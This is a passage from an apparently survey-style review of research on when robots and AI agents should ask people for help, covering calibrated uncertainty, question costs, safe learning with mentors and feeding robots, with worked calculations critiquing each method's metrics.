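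Much of that demand arose because the researchers had made many of the instructions vague on purpose, so an owner who speaks precisely would hear far fewer questions. In simulation, the robot asked for help with 18% of instructions that used odd names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and 69% of those that were vague about direction. In a small test with a two-armed robot, where every instruction was ambiguous, it asked for help in nine of ten trials and succeeded in nine.

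The person also has to label examples before the robot asks anything. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. If a question takes 15 seconds to answer, a person could answer 960 of them in four hours. Ren and colleagues imagine that a robot could collect these labels from its user at home, but a user might reasonably prefer a robot that asks a little too often from the first day.

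In one kitchen example, a robot using KnowNo was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option, so the robot did not ask. It succeeded by luck, because the person meant the top one. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. A person who meant the other drawer would not have discovered the mistake until they looked for the soda.

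### Act, ask or hand over the controls

A few words from a person can clear up a vague instruction, but if a robot understands the instruction and lacks the skill to carry it out, somebody has to show it how. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system that tries to tell these two problems apart, using a method they call uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS).

The robot arm has a control program trained on human demonstrations. UPS first has the program generate ten possible movements. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras would show after a movement, simulates the result of each one, and a vision-language model describes each result in a sentence. UPS merges the duplicates and adds "none of the above". A second vision-language model then judges which descriptions fit the instruction, and conformal prediction removes the implausible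 ones. What the robot does next depends on what is left:

- If one movement is left, the robot carries it out.
- If several options are left, it asks a question in words, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks the options again.
- If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over and correct the movement with a hand controller.

After a batch of takeovers, the researchers train a small extra network on the difference between what the person did and what the program would have done. The original program stays the same, and the extra network adjusts the robot's movements where a correction seems necessary. The robot can learn from its helper this way, unlike the frozen agent in Ask4Help.

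Vision-language models tend to be overconfident in this role. Suppose that the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten movements end at the right-hand hole. A model that only compares the movements with the instruction is likely to pick the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list what the user might mean, give each meaning a probability, and then judge the options under each meaning:

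P(option) = sum over meanings of P(option | meaning) × P(meaning)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "right-handed" and 0.3 to "left-handed", the right-hand hole gets about 0.7. "None of the above" gets about 0.3, because no movement would suit a left-handed user. Both are above a threshold of 0.25, so the robot keeps both options and asks the user. If the user is left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests a takeover. The person answers an easy question first and has to pick up the controller only if the answer shows that they need to.

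Yuan and colleagues also changed the calibration so that the list should include every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo's needed to include only one. This change is meant to prevent lucky guesses like the one about the drawer, but it can also produce pointless questions. For example, they classed "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable" as ambiguous and wanted the robot to ask about it, even though the person has already said that any bin will do.

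### What the corrections cost

The researchers tested UPS on two tasks with a real robot arm: putting a cup into one of two bins, labelled "clean" and "dirty", and fitting a table leg into one of two holes. A third task, in simulation, was to place a square nut on a peg. For each task they calibrated on 80 instructions and tested on 40, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%.

In the cup task, the control program alone succeeded in 35% of trials. An earlier method that picks among movements without calibration reached 80% on clear instructions and 50% on ambiguous ones. UPS reached 85% and 65% when it could ask questions, then 90% and 80% after it also learned from takeovers. In the other two tasks, the world model predicted the fine contact between parts poorly, and UPS fell short of its target.

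Yuan and colleagues measured the burden on the person by dividing the number of steps in which the person intervened by the length of the run. They compared UPS with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and intervenes when they choose, and with EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when several copies of its control program disagree.

| Share of steps with an intervention | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
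|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Table leg in hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut on peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger probably asks so often because disagreement about movements is a poor predictor of failure. There are many good ways to pick up a cup, so copies of a program can disagree about how to do it even when each would succeed.

The UPS figures depend on how much a question counts. Yuan and colleagues counted a question that didn't lead to a takeover as one intervention step, reasoning that answering is easier than correcting the robot by hand. That's true, but a step is one tick of the robot's controller, typically a fraction of a second, and nobody can read a question, look at the table and reply that quickly.

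As a rough calculation, suppose a run lasts 30 seconds and UPS asks one question for each ambiguous instruction and none for the clear ones, which averages half a question per run. In the cup task, UPS is ahead of HG-DAgger by 4% of a run, so it stays ahead only if a question takes less than 8% of a run, or 2.4 seconds. The limit is 0.6 seconds for the table leg and about 8.5 seconds for the simulated nut. Against EnsembleDAgger, the limits are 6 seconds for the cup and around 13 for the other two tasks. With a more realistic allowance for the time questions take, UPS would therefore stay ahead of EnsembleDAgger, at least if the questions are short, but it would probably lose its advantage over HG-DAgger on the real arm.

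But the comparison also leaves out the constant watching that HG-DAgger requires. If watching counted, HG-DAgger's share would be 100% in every row. UPS very likely saves people attention, but the intervention rates show this poorly. The rates also omit the labelling, which has to be redone whenever the robot learns from a batch of takeovers, because its movements have changed.

A fixed penalty per question also doesn't account for some questions being harder to answer than others. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and so to more questions. Their robot asks about the feature that best separates the candidate objects. If two features separate them equally well, it asks about the one that people remember more easily, according to a survey of 1,200 people. For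 example, a person who wants a particular book may remember that it is red but not what is printed on the cover. In tests on 120 scenes, the robot identified the right object 88.5% of the time.

### Putting accuracy and questions into one number

Someone choosing between two robots may have to decide whether better help is worth more interruptions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose a single score for comparing them, which they call clarification utility:

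utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

Accuracy is the share of steps at which the robot gave the right help. The formula counts each question as an extra step at which the robot gave no help.

He and colleagues developed the score for a robot that lives with a simulated person for several days. Every hour, for 12 hours a day, the robot sees the start of an activity and must work out what the person is trying to do and how to help. It can ask about either, up to a daily limit, and it remembers earlier days. Versions that could ask generally gave better help than versions that couldn't. One version that decided when to ask from a couple of written examples was accurate but asked the most questions. Two trained versions were about as accurate but asked fewer, often asking many at the start and fewer once they knew the person's habits.

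The score is easy to calculate, but it makes questions very expensive. Take a robot that is right 90% of the time and asks one question every two steps:

0.90 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.60

A robot that never asks and is right 65% of the time scores 0.65, so it ranks above the robot that asks every two steps. Over a 12-step day, the asking robot asks 6 questions and makes 1.2 mistakes, while the silent one makes 4.2 mistakes. By this ranking, avoiding three mistakes isn't worth answering six questions. The asking robot would need an accuracy above 97.5% to beat the silent one. If the silent robot were right 67% of the time, the asking robot would rank lower even with perfect accuracy, because its score can't exceed 1 / 1.5, or 0.667.

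By the same arithmetic, one more question raises the score only if it raises the chance of giving the right help by more than the robot's current score. At a score of 0.65, a question has to add more than 65 percentage points. So even if the answer always led to the right help, the robot should ask only when its chance of being right without asking is below 35%.

He and colleagues did not train their main version on this score. It earned 1 for correctly staying silent, 1 − c for a necessary question, −c for an unnecessary one and −1 for a mistake that a question would have prevented, where c is the price of asking. If p is its chance of being right alone, silence earns 2p − 1 on average and a question earns 1 − p − c, so asking pays when

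p < (2 − c) / 3

When c is 0.2, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. When that chance is between 35% and 60%, the training therefore rewards questions that would lower a utility of 0.65.

### When mistakes are dangerous

Whether the silent robot deserves its higher rank depends on what a mistake costs. The asking robot makes 25 fewer mistakes in 100 steps and asks 50 more questions, so it is the better choice if a mistake is worse than two questions. With a question priced at 1, the totals for 100 steps are:

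| Cost of one mistake | Silent robot: 35 mistakes | Asking robot: 10 mistakes, 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 175 | 100 |
| 20 | 700 | 250 |

Many people would rather get the wrong cushion than answer two questions, and for them the score ranks the robots correctly. But the ranking is badly wrong when the mistake is bringing the wrong medicine. He and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalizes every question equally. It also penalizes every mistake equally, which matters more here. One of their trained versions has separate penalties for questions and mistakes, so a designer could make it more cautious, but the extra questions would then worsen its score.

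Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts from the costs instead. A robot can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20 and an ambiguous one 5. Asking costs 1 if the instruction was clear, nothing if it was ambiguous and 2 if it was unsafe, because a person who insists may talk the robot into it. If an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, acting is better than asking when

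20 × (1 − p) < p + 2 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 18/19, or about 95%. If the only alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous", the robot needs 5/6, or about 83%. It can therefore guess fairly freely about which mug to bring and still check before it does anything that might hurt somebody. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are accurate, so Derner calibrates them on examples with known answers, as KnowNo does with its threshold.

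On household instructions, this method had an average cost of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, although the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The tests used written instructions and small language models, and no robot physically carried out the instructions.

The option to refuse matters because even the asking robot, at 90% accuracy, averages more than one mistake in a 12-step day. If those mistakes could injure someone, neither robot should be working in the house, whatever its score. A robot that refuses the riskiest jobs would be safer, but it would leave those jobs to the person.

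## Asking for help in conditions the agent was not trained for

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new situations resemble its calibration set. But a robot is most likely to need a person when a situation is different, for example when a cleaning robot trained in a flat moves to a house with a staircase. Its confidence is also least reliable then, because all its past successes and mistakes were in flats.

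### Asking after the mistake

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall. In this failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, the agent had learned to run right instead of to reach the coin, because both had earned the same reward throughout training.

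The agent asked an expert for its next move whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The expert was a second agent trained on the new levels. Even a little help improved the results, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

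For the same amount of help, asking at random moments worked clearly better than asking when confidence was low. Trinh and colleagues suspect the random requests came earlier, when the expert could still steer the character to the coin. A detector for unusual inputs did about as well as random asking.

To find out what was going wrong, the researchers trained two help policies directly on the test levels, which a designer could not normally do. One policy received the game screen as input. It asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and it asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Apparently the agent's internal state contained no information about the coin, so a help policy that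 relied on that state could not detect when the agent was about to miss it. Ask4Help's help network also relies on its agent's internal state, so it could fail in the same way in a home that contains something new and important.

### The YRC-Bench benchmark

A comparison in one video game is limited evidence. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 19 environments with a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "Yield and Request Control". A novice and an expert share one body, which may be a game character or a robot. At every step, an assistance policy decides which of them chooses the next action, so it has to learn when to hand control to the expert and when to return it to the novice.

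The agent never interacts with the expert during training. The designer has only the novice and the environment it has already mastered, and must use them to prepare an assistance policy for a new environment and an unknown helper. The manufacturer of a home robot is in much the same position, since it has not seen the buyer or their home.

The environments come from three existing collections:

- MiniGrid provides three small grid worlds. In one of them, the novice learns to find a key and unlock a door on a 5 × 5 grid, then has to do it on an 8 × 8 grid.
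- Procgen provides 11 video games, with easy levels for training and hard ones for testing.
- CLIPort provides five tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as packing boxes, with new object shapes and colours in the test.

In the grid worlds and games, the expert is an agent that the researchers trained on the test conditions. For the robot arm, it is a program with handwritten rules.

Each step that the expert takes costs α times the average reward that the expert earns per step, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that the expert earns 10 points in a run of 100 steps, or 0.1 points per step. If α is 0.5, each step of help costs 0.05 points. In this invented example, 20 well-chosen steps are worth much more than constant help:

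| Who acts | Reward | Cost of help | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice throughout | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Expert throughout | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert for 20 steps, novice for 80 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

When α is 1, a policy that hands over the whole run scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues tested every policy at six values of α and combined the results into one number, the area under the curve of score against α. Neither this score nor the expert proportion reflects how often control switches.

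### Choosing a policy without seeing the test

Most assistance policies have a setting to choose, such as the confidence below which the agent asks. The best setting depends on how badly the novice copes with the new conditions and how good the expert is, and the designer can't test either. Danesh and colleagues' solution is to simulate the handover in the familiar environment:

1. Train a weakened copy of the novice, with half the usual training or, for the robot arm, with 10 demonstrations instead of 100.
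2. Use the original novice as the expert, since it has mastered this environment.
3. Run the pair together with different settings and keep the setting that scores best.

The weakened copy should struggle in the familiar environment about as much as the novice will struggle in the new one. The designer therefore needs a rough estimate of how the novice will do in the new conditions, which is hard to get for a home where nobody has tested it. The researchers also matched the two only loosely, accepting copies that scored up to five times as high as the novice did in the test. They left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable copy. They found that the method chose settings badly in many of those environments, so the published results probably overstate how well it works.

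### How far the methods fell short

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods. Five were confidence rules, including one based on the gap between the two most likely actions, which Chi and colleagues used in *Just Ask*. Others used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns what ordinary inputs look like, so that the agent asks for help when an input is too far from them. The comparison also included random asking at a tuned frequency and three fixed rules: always use the expert, never use the expert, or toss a coin at each step.

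No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several, and the confidence rules did better than the anomaly detector in ten. Methods that used the simulated handover to choose their settings came first in 14 environments. This is good evidence that the simulation helps, although a fixed rule did better in the other five.

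The researchers estimated the best possible score, the oracle, by training assistance policies with the real expert in the test conditions. Simple methods came close to the oracle in three environments: the locked door, a climbing game, and a grid with a strip of deadly lava. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the novice's confidence drops sharply near the lava, so a rule based on confidence triggers a request for help at the right time. However, the novice had already met lava in training, in a smaller grid. The same rule may not work for a robot near a staircase if it has never met stairs, because its confidence may not drop there.

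The robot arm did worst. In the box-packing task, the best practical methods scored 0.73, while the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83. In the other four tasks, the weakest oracle led by 21% to 40%.

When the researchers chose the settings using the real test conditions, the scores barely changed in most environments, but replacing the candidate policies with the oracle's gave large improvements in 10 of the 19. A rule that compares one number with one threshold is apparently too simple, however well it is tuned. The oracle also did better in 15 environments when it received the raw observations than when it received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities, which fits the CoinRun result.

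A designer can't copy the oracle before the robot arrives, because the oracle needs practice with the expert in the new conditions. A robot that keeps learning on the job could get that practice, but its owner would have to provide the help while it learned.

### When one mistake is enough

A robot that asks for help too late at the top of a staircase may not get another attempt, whereas an agent that asks too late in CoinRun loses a coin and starts afresh on the next level. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when an agent can learn safely even though some mistakes can't be undone. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a crashed vehicle, and calls the expert a mentor.

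Most learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour and repeat what works. This is dangerous when a robot needs to find out whether a dark strip on the floor is a rug or a drop. The usual measure of success still permits this approach, because it requires only that the average loss per step approaches zero. One fall down the stairs barely changes the average over a million steps, however much damage it does.

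Plaut and colleagues instead give each step a payoff μ, the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step if none has happened before. The chance of getting through a run of T steps is the product of the payoffs:

P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A robot that is 99.99% safe at every step has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. It never observes how safe each step was. If it rolls along the edge of a stair and stays upright, it doesn't learn how close it came to falling. It learns only from a human mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation whenever it asks.

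The agent's regret is the logarithm of this product if the mentor had chosen every action, minus the logarithm of the product for the agent's own actions. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer, which would make the agent almost as safe as its mentor. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

In general, a robot can't reliably avoid catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero. For example, a huge building might have thousands of landings, where the safe direction at each is unrelated to the safe direction at any other. There can be far more landings than questions, and the robot has to guess wherever it doesn't ask. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks this rarely in such a world is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never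 would.

### Carrying advice from one step to the next

Two assumptions make safe learning possible. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn in a world where mistakes do no lasting harm. (The technical condition is that the set of policies the mentor might follow has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are also not too concentrated.) And advice must carry over to similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, then a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too. In symbols, with x for the current situation and x′ for an earlier one:

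|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

L is a constant that limits how quickly old advice can become dangerous as the robot moves. Near a staircase it has to be large. Suppose the mentor tells the robot to drive forward when it is 30 cm from the edge, and the same movement at 10 cm would certainly make it fall. The risk goes from zero to certainty over 20 cm, so L is at least 0.05 per centimetre. At 29 cm, the assumption then allows a 5% risk if the robot reuses the advice it received at 30 cm. To limit that risk to 0.1%, the robot could use only advice it received within 0.2 mm of its present position.

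Similarity can be measured by something other than physical distance. If the risk jumps at a particular point, a better description of the situation would place the two sides of that point far apart. The robot needs to measure how close it is to situations it has asked about before, but it doesn't need to know L or have the full description.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm combines learning with a check for unfamiliar situations:

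1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's answers so far.
2. The robot looks for a similar situation among those it previously asked about because they were unfamiliar, considering only those in which the mentor chose this same action.
3. If the closest one is within a distance ε, the robot carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.

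The robot also occasionally asks at random in familiar situations, to keep correcting the learning algorithm. The learning limits how many wrong actions the robot takes, and the similarity check limits the extra risk from each one to L × ε. A robot with a longer planned run uses a smaller ε, so it asks in situations that a robot with a shorter run would treat as familiar. The total extra risk can therefore shrink even though the robot takes more steps and could fall on any of them.

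### How many questions safety takes

A robot can avoid falling downstairs by never moving, but then it can't clean anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the proof to agents that also have to earn reward. It compares the robot with a mentor who starts in the same place and acts independently. Some earlier theories instead compared the robot with what the mentor would do from the robot's current position. By that measure, a robot that has fallen downstairs and broken is still performing well, because nobody could do better from there.

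They prove that the robot's average reward approaches the mentor's and that its rate of asking approaches zero, without any resets or prior knowledge of the environment. But the rate may fall extremely slowly. If n numbers describe the robot's situation, the limit on its rate of asking shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Dividing that limit by ten therefore requires a run 10^(2n + 2) times as long:

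| Numbers describing the situation | Increase in run length needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (distance to the edge) | 10,000 times |
| 2 (distance and speed) | 1 million times |
| 5 | 1 trillion times |
| 10 | 10²² times |

At one decision per second, a trillion steps take about 32,000 years, and a camera image contains far more than five numbers. These are worst-case limits, so a real robot could do much better, especially if it started with a record of the mentor's past decisions. Still, the theorem shows only that a robot can become both safe and self-sufficient, and doesn't guarantee that this will happen in a practical amount of time.

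The proof also assumes that the robot measures similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The CoinRun agent would misjudge similarity if its internal representation left out the coin, because a level with the coin in the middle would look the same to it as a level without the coin. A robot would have the same problem if its representation left out the drop.

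### Learning which states cannot be undone

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents to recognise irreversible states from experience. In a typical one, a robot arm has knocked an object off the table and can't reach it. Their system, PAINT, learns to avoid such states, but it asks for help only after it classifies its current state as irreversible. A person then resets the scene.

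The person also labels which of the robot's recent states were reversible. Every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, so the person can find the change by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels. PAINT uses the labels to train a classifier, and the agent asks for a reset when the estimated chance that its state is reversible is below 50%. During training, the agent also gets a lower reward for entering an irreversible state than any the task can give.

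In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug around a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or about one reset per 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. PAINT also needed about 1,000 labels for the mug task and 2,100 for the peg task. If a person spent five seconds on each label, labeling would take roughly an hour and a half for the mug and three hours for the peg, not counting the time spent on resets.

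PAINT suits a laboratory, where somebody can pick up a mug 80 times. On a staircase, a robot using PAINT would ask for help only after falling, and it would learn to avoid the edge only after repeated falls. The robot might get an earlier warning if it applied the classifier to the state it expected to reach next, but the classifier would still need examples of irreversible states to learn from. A designer could collect those in simulation and let the robot ask a mentor about anything the simulation didn't cover.

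### A mentor who is wrong, slow or absent

Plaut and colleagues guarantee an agent's performance only relative to its mentor's. If the mentor's choices lead to a fall in one run out of five, an agent that matches the mentor will fall about as often. They argue in their 2024 paper that dangerous applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if no such mentor exists. That standard is hard for a remote helper with a poor camera view to meet, and people do give wrong answers, as one did to a driverless taxi in Austin. The helper may also be new to the conditions that confused the robot. YRC-Bench avoids this difficulty by giving the novice an expert that has already mastered the test environment or follows rules written for that environment.

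The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before the world changes. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels five metres in the ten seconds a person takes to reply, so it has to stop first or ask five metres before it reaches a hazard such as stairs. To ask that early, it would have to recognise that an unfamiliar situation is coming, which is harder than recognising that it is already in one.

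Sometimes, as in San Francisco's blackout, too few people are free to answer. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that an expert is rarely available when conditions change, and proposes a controller that recovers without one. The controller combines actions suggested by several networks, giving less weight to uncertain networks, and each network then learns from the combined action. This worked in simulated control tasks when a sensor failed, gave shifted readings or became noisier, provided that training had randomly hidden some inputs from the networks. The method relies on some networks still being right. If every network had learned to run past the coin, they would all suggest doing so, and learning from the combined action would reinforce the mistake.

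The agent's other option is to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a policy that acts only where its training data supports a confident choice. The policy should rarely stop in the environment it was trained in, and whenever it acts in a new one, it should perform as well as the expert. Training requires recordings of the states an expert passes through in the new environment, though not of the expert's actions, so an expert has to work there before the robot can judge where to stop.

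Yuan and colleagues argue that when a robot detects that it is uncertain or incapable, it should look for a way to resolve the problem rather than always stopping. Some robots can't stop safely. A wheeled robot can wait on a landing until somebody comes home, but a two-legged robot may fall over if it freezes mid-step.

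## A feeding robot that estimates how tiring its questions are

A feeding robot can safely stop whenever it is unsure, but the person it is feeding then goes without the next bite. The robot also asks that person for help, and there may be nobody else in the room to answer. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) built a robot that predicts how tiring a question will be and asks only if the answer seems worth the effort of answering. Ask4Help's designers chose how much to penalize each request for help, whereas this robot bases its estimate on people's ratings of questions, and the estimate can rise when the robot has just asked several.

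### Six ways to use a fork

About a million people in the United States cannot eat without assistance. A typical grocery store stocks over 40,000 items, so a feeding robot will often encounter foods it has never practised on. Banerjee and colleagues' robot can pick up a piece of food in six ways, holding the fork at one of three angles and turning it along or across the piece. All six work on cantaloupe. A baby carrot needs the tines across its length, and a slice of banana is so soft that the fork has to go in at a tilt.

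The researchers treat this as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly sees some features of a situation, picks an action, and finds out only how well that action worked. Here the features are 2,048 numbers that a neural network computes from a photo of the food, and the feedback is whether the robot picked it up. Bandits are simpler than navigation because one choice doesn't affect the next situation.

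A standard algorithm called LinUCB estimates each method's chance of success and adds a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot gains experience with similar food. It then tries the method with the highest total, so it sometimes tests a method it knows little about. Banerjee and colleagues added a seventh choice, which is to ask the person which method to use. The robot asks when

G > w × predicted workload

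G = (estimate for second-best method + its margin) − (estimate for best method − its margin)

G is how much worse the method that looks best could be than the runner-up if both estimates are off by their full margins. A higher w makes the robot ask less.

This only approximates the value of an answer. If the robot has never seen cantaloupe, all its margins may be wide and G may be large, even though any method would work and an answer wouldn't help.

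### Putting a price on a question

To predict workload, the researchers ran an online study in which people answered questions from an imaginary feeding robot. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who restricted their movements to simulate the effects of a stroke, and 89 people without limitations. Each person went through 12 conditions in about an hour and a half. The conditions varied in the difficulty of the questions (easy or hard), the time between them (one or two minutes) and what else the person was doing (nothing, adding numbers or transcribing a video).

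Some questions were multiple choice, some required people to draw a box around a piece of food, and some were open-ended, such as why the robot had failed to pick up the cantaloupe. After each question, people rated their workload on five scales adapted from NASA-TLX. The final score uses only three: demand (40%), effort (40%) and time pressure (20%). It leaves out frustration, which repeated questions seem likely to cause.

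The researchers then fitted a formula that divides time into ten-second steps:

predicted workload = starting level + effect of this question + effects of recent questions

The size of each effect depends on the question's difficulty, the type of answer and what else the person is doing.

Suppose that the robot is looking at a slice of banana. It gives pushing the fork straight down a 60% chance of success, with a margin of 15 points, and tilting the fork a 55% chance, with a margin of 30. G is then (0.55 + 0.30) − (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.40. With w set to 1 and invented effects, the same question is worth asking after a pause but not straight after two others:

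| | After a pause | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| This question | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Question 10 seconds ago | – | 0.15 |
| Question 20 seconds ago | – | 0.10 |
| Predicted workload | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| G | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Decision | Ask | Try alone |

When the robot tries alone, it tilts the fork, because that method has the higher total (0.85 against 0.75). The rule allows only asking now or acting now. A robot could also wait until the person finishes chewing and then ask, which might often be better than either.

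The ratings provide little evidence that a question's estimated workload should rise when it closely follows others. Questions in the online study came at least a minute apart, so it provided little data on questions in quick succession. In the later test with a real robot, the formula used for most participants counted questions from the previous 50 seconds, but it predicted ratings no better than a version that ignored earlier questions. For the one participant with a mobility limitation, the researchers used a formula that always gave the same question the same estimate, regardless of earlier questions. In simulation, they required every question from the last 100 seconds to add to the workload. A third question in a row probably is more tiring than the first, but the researchers mostly assumed this rather than measuring it.

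### A small difference between groups

People with mobility limitations and the therapists found the questions slightly more tiring, with an average score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for everyone else. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the researchers asked people without limitations only about mental demand, not physical demand.

This small gap had a large effect in simulation. The researchers fitted a separate formula to each group and tested the robot on picking up bananas and carrots, using records of real attempts. They scored each policy as 0.7 × success per attempt − 0.3 × the rise in predicted workload. The robot succeeded on 29% of attempts when it never asked and 73% when it always asked.

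| Ratings behind the formula | Foods the selective robot asked about | Its success per attempt | Its score | Score if always asking | Score if never asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without limitations | 87% | 67% | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.354 |
| People with limitations and therapists | 33% | 34% | 0.342 | 0.359 | 0.354 |
| Everyone | 67% | 50% | 0.376 | 0.359 | 0.343 |

In the second row, the selective robot scores no better than always or never asking, and its attempts fail twice as often as in the first row. Banerjee and colleagues still take the second row as a sign that the robot adapts to people who find questions more tiring.

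The formulas also differ far more than the ratings they were fitted to. When the simulated robot always asked, predicted workload fell from 0.5 to 0.23 under the formula for people without limitations and rose to 1.0 under the formula for people with them. It also rose to 1.0 under the formula for everyone, although 86% of the ratings behind that formula came from people without limitations. The way the researchers fitted the formulas probably explains more of the difference than disability does. A designer who trusted these formulas could give disabled people a much less capable robot to spare them work that they rated as only slightly more tiring than other people did.

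### Three policies at the table

Banerjee and colleagues then tested a robot arm with 19 people, 18 without mobility limitations and one with multiple sclerosis. Each plate held a piece of banana, carrot and cantaloupe, and the robot had up to three attempts at each piece. People answered its questions aloud.

| Average result | Never asks | Asks selectively | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces picked up, out of 3 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
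| Success per attempt | 38% | 68% | 87% |
| Questions per plate | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 5 | 1.24 | 2.26 | 3.03 |
| Change in workload score | −0.02 | +0.21 | +0.39 |

The selective robot usually asked about the banana and picked up the other two pieces without asking. Compared with a robot that never asked, it picked up one extra piece for about every three questions. Compared with the selective robot, one that asked constantly picked up one extra piece for about every eight additional questions, so most people would probably prefer the selective robot.

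It's harder to tell whether the workload formula contributed to this. Both policies that asked questions raised the workload score by about 0.13 per question relative to never asking, so counting the questions would have predicted the result almost as well. The researchers didn't test a robot that used G with a fixed penalty for each question.

The participant with multiple sclerosis rated the workload as low under all three policies. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because the questions were easy and the participant was used to asking for help in daily life. One person's ratings can't show how disabled people in general would respond, but they don't support the simulated robot's caution. The participant also said that wearing sensors to measure workload would add stress, which is a good reason to predict workload from the questions instead.

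### Failures are tiring too

*A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the earlier workload model to choose what to ask as well as when. The robot can ask a person to name a food, draw a box around it, choose between skewering, scooping and twirling, or mark where the fork should go. It weighs its confidence in each part of the job against the workload of asking about that part. It also stores answers about foods and methods and reuses them when it sees something similar, so the person doesn't have to correct the same mistake at every meal.

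The researchers took this robot to the homes of two people who need help with eating, a woman with multiple sclerosis and a man with a spinal cord injury. Both were more satisfied with it than with a robot that always asked for help or one that never did. One already used a tablet every day and said that answering a few more questions on it took little extra effort, but would have preferred voice control. The other found it frustrating to wait while the robot moved, and had to wait more when it failed more often.

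The 2024 workload formula has no term for that frustration. In the simulations, predicted workload fell to zero or nearly zero when the robot never asked, even though it needed three or four attempts per piece of food. If the formula counted the burden of waiting through failed attempts, the robot would ask sooner.

### What other robots could reuse

Designers of other robots could also survey the people who will answer, estimate how tiring each type of question is, and compare that with the benefit of asking. But they shouldn't reuse the feeding robot's numbers, because its user is already looking at the plate, and a failed attempt usually just wastes a little time or squashes a piece of banana. A nurse or a remote operator has to leave other work and take in an unfamiliar scene. The feeding robot's design also assumed that the user was doing nothing else, so a robot in a busy home would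 have to detect when someone is watching television or talking.

The bandit suits separate choices, such as those a robot makes for each piece of food. Jiang and colleagues' learned policy did better than a LinUCB bandit baseline in exploration, where each move affects the next.

Interruptions can also be worth having. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared three ways to teach a household robot about a person's belongings. The EgoAsk robot was rated the most interruptive on average, but 11 of 18 people ranked it first, and overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three. When people had to lead the teaching, they found it harder to keep track of what the robot still needed to be taught.

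### Fewer questions and less control

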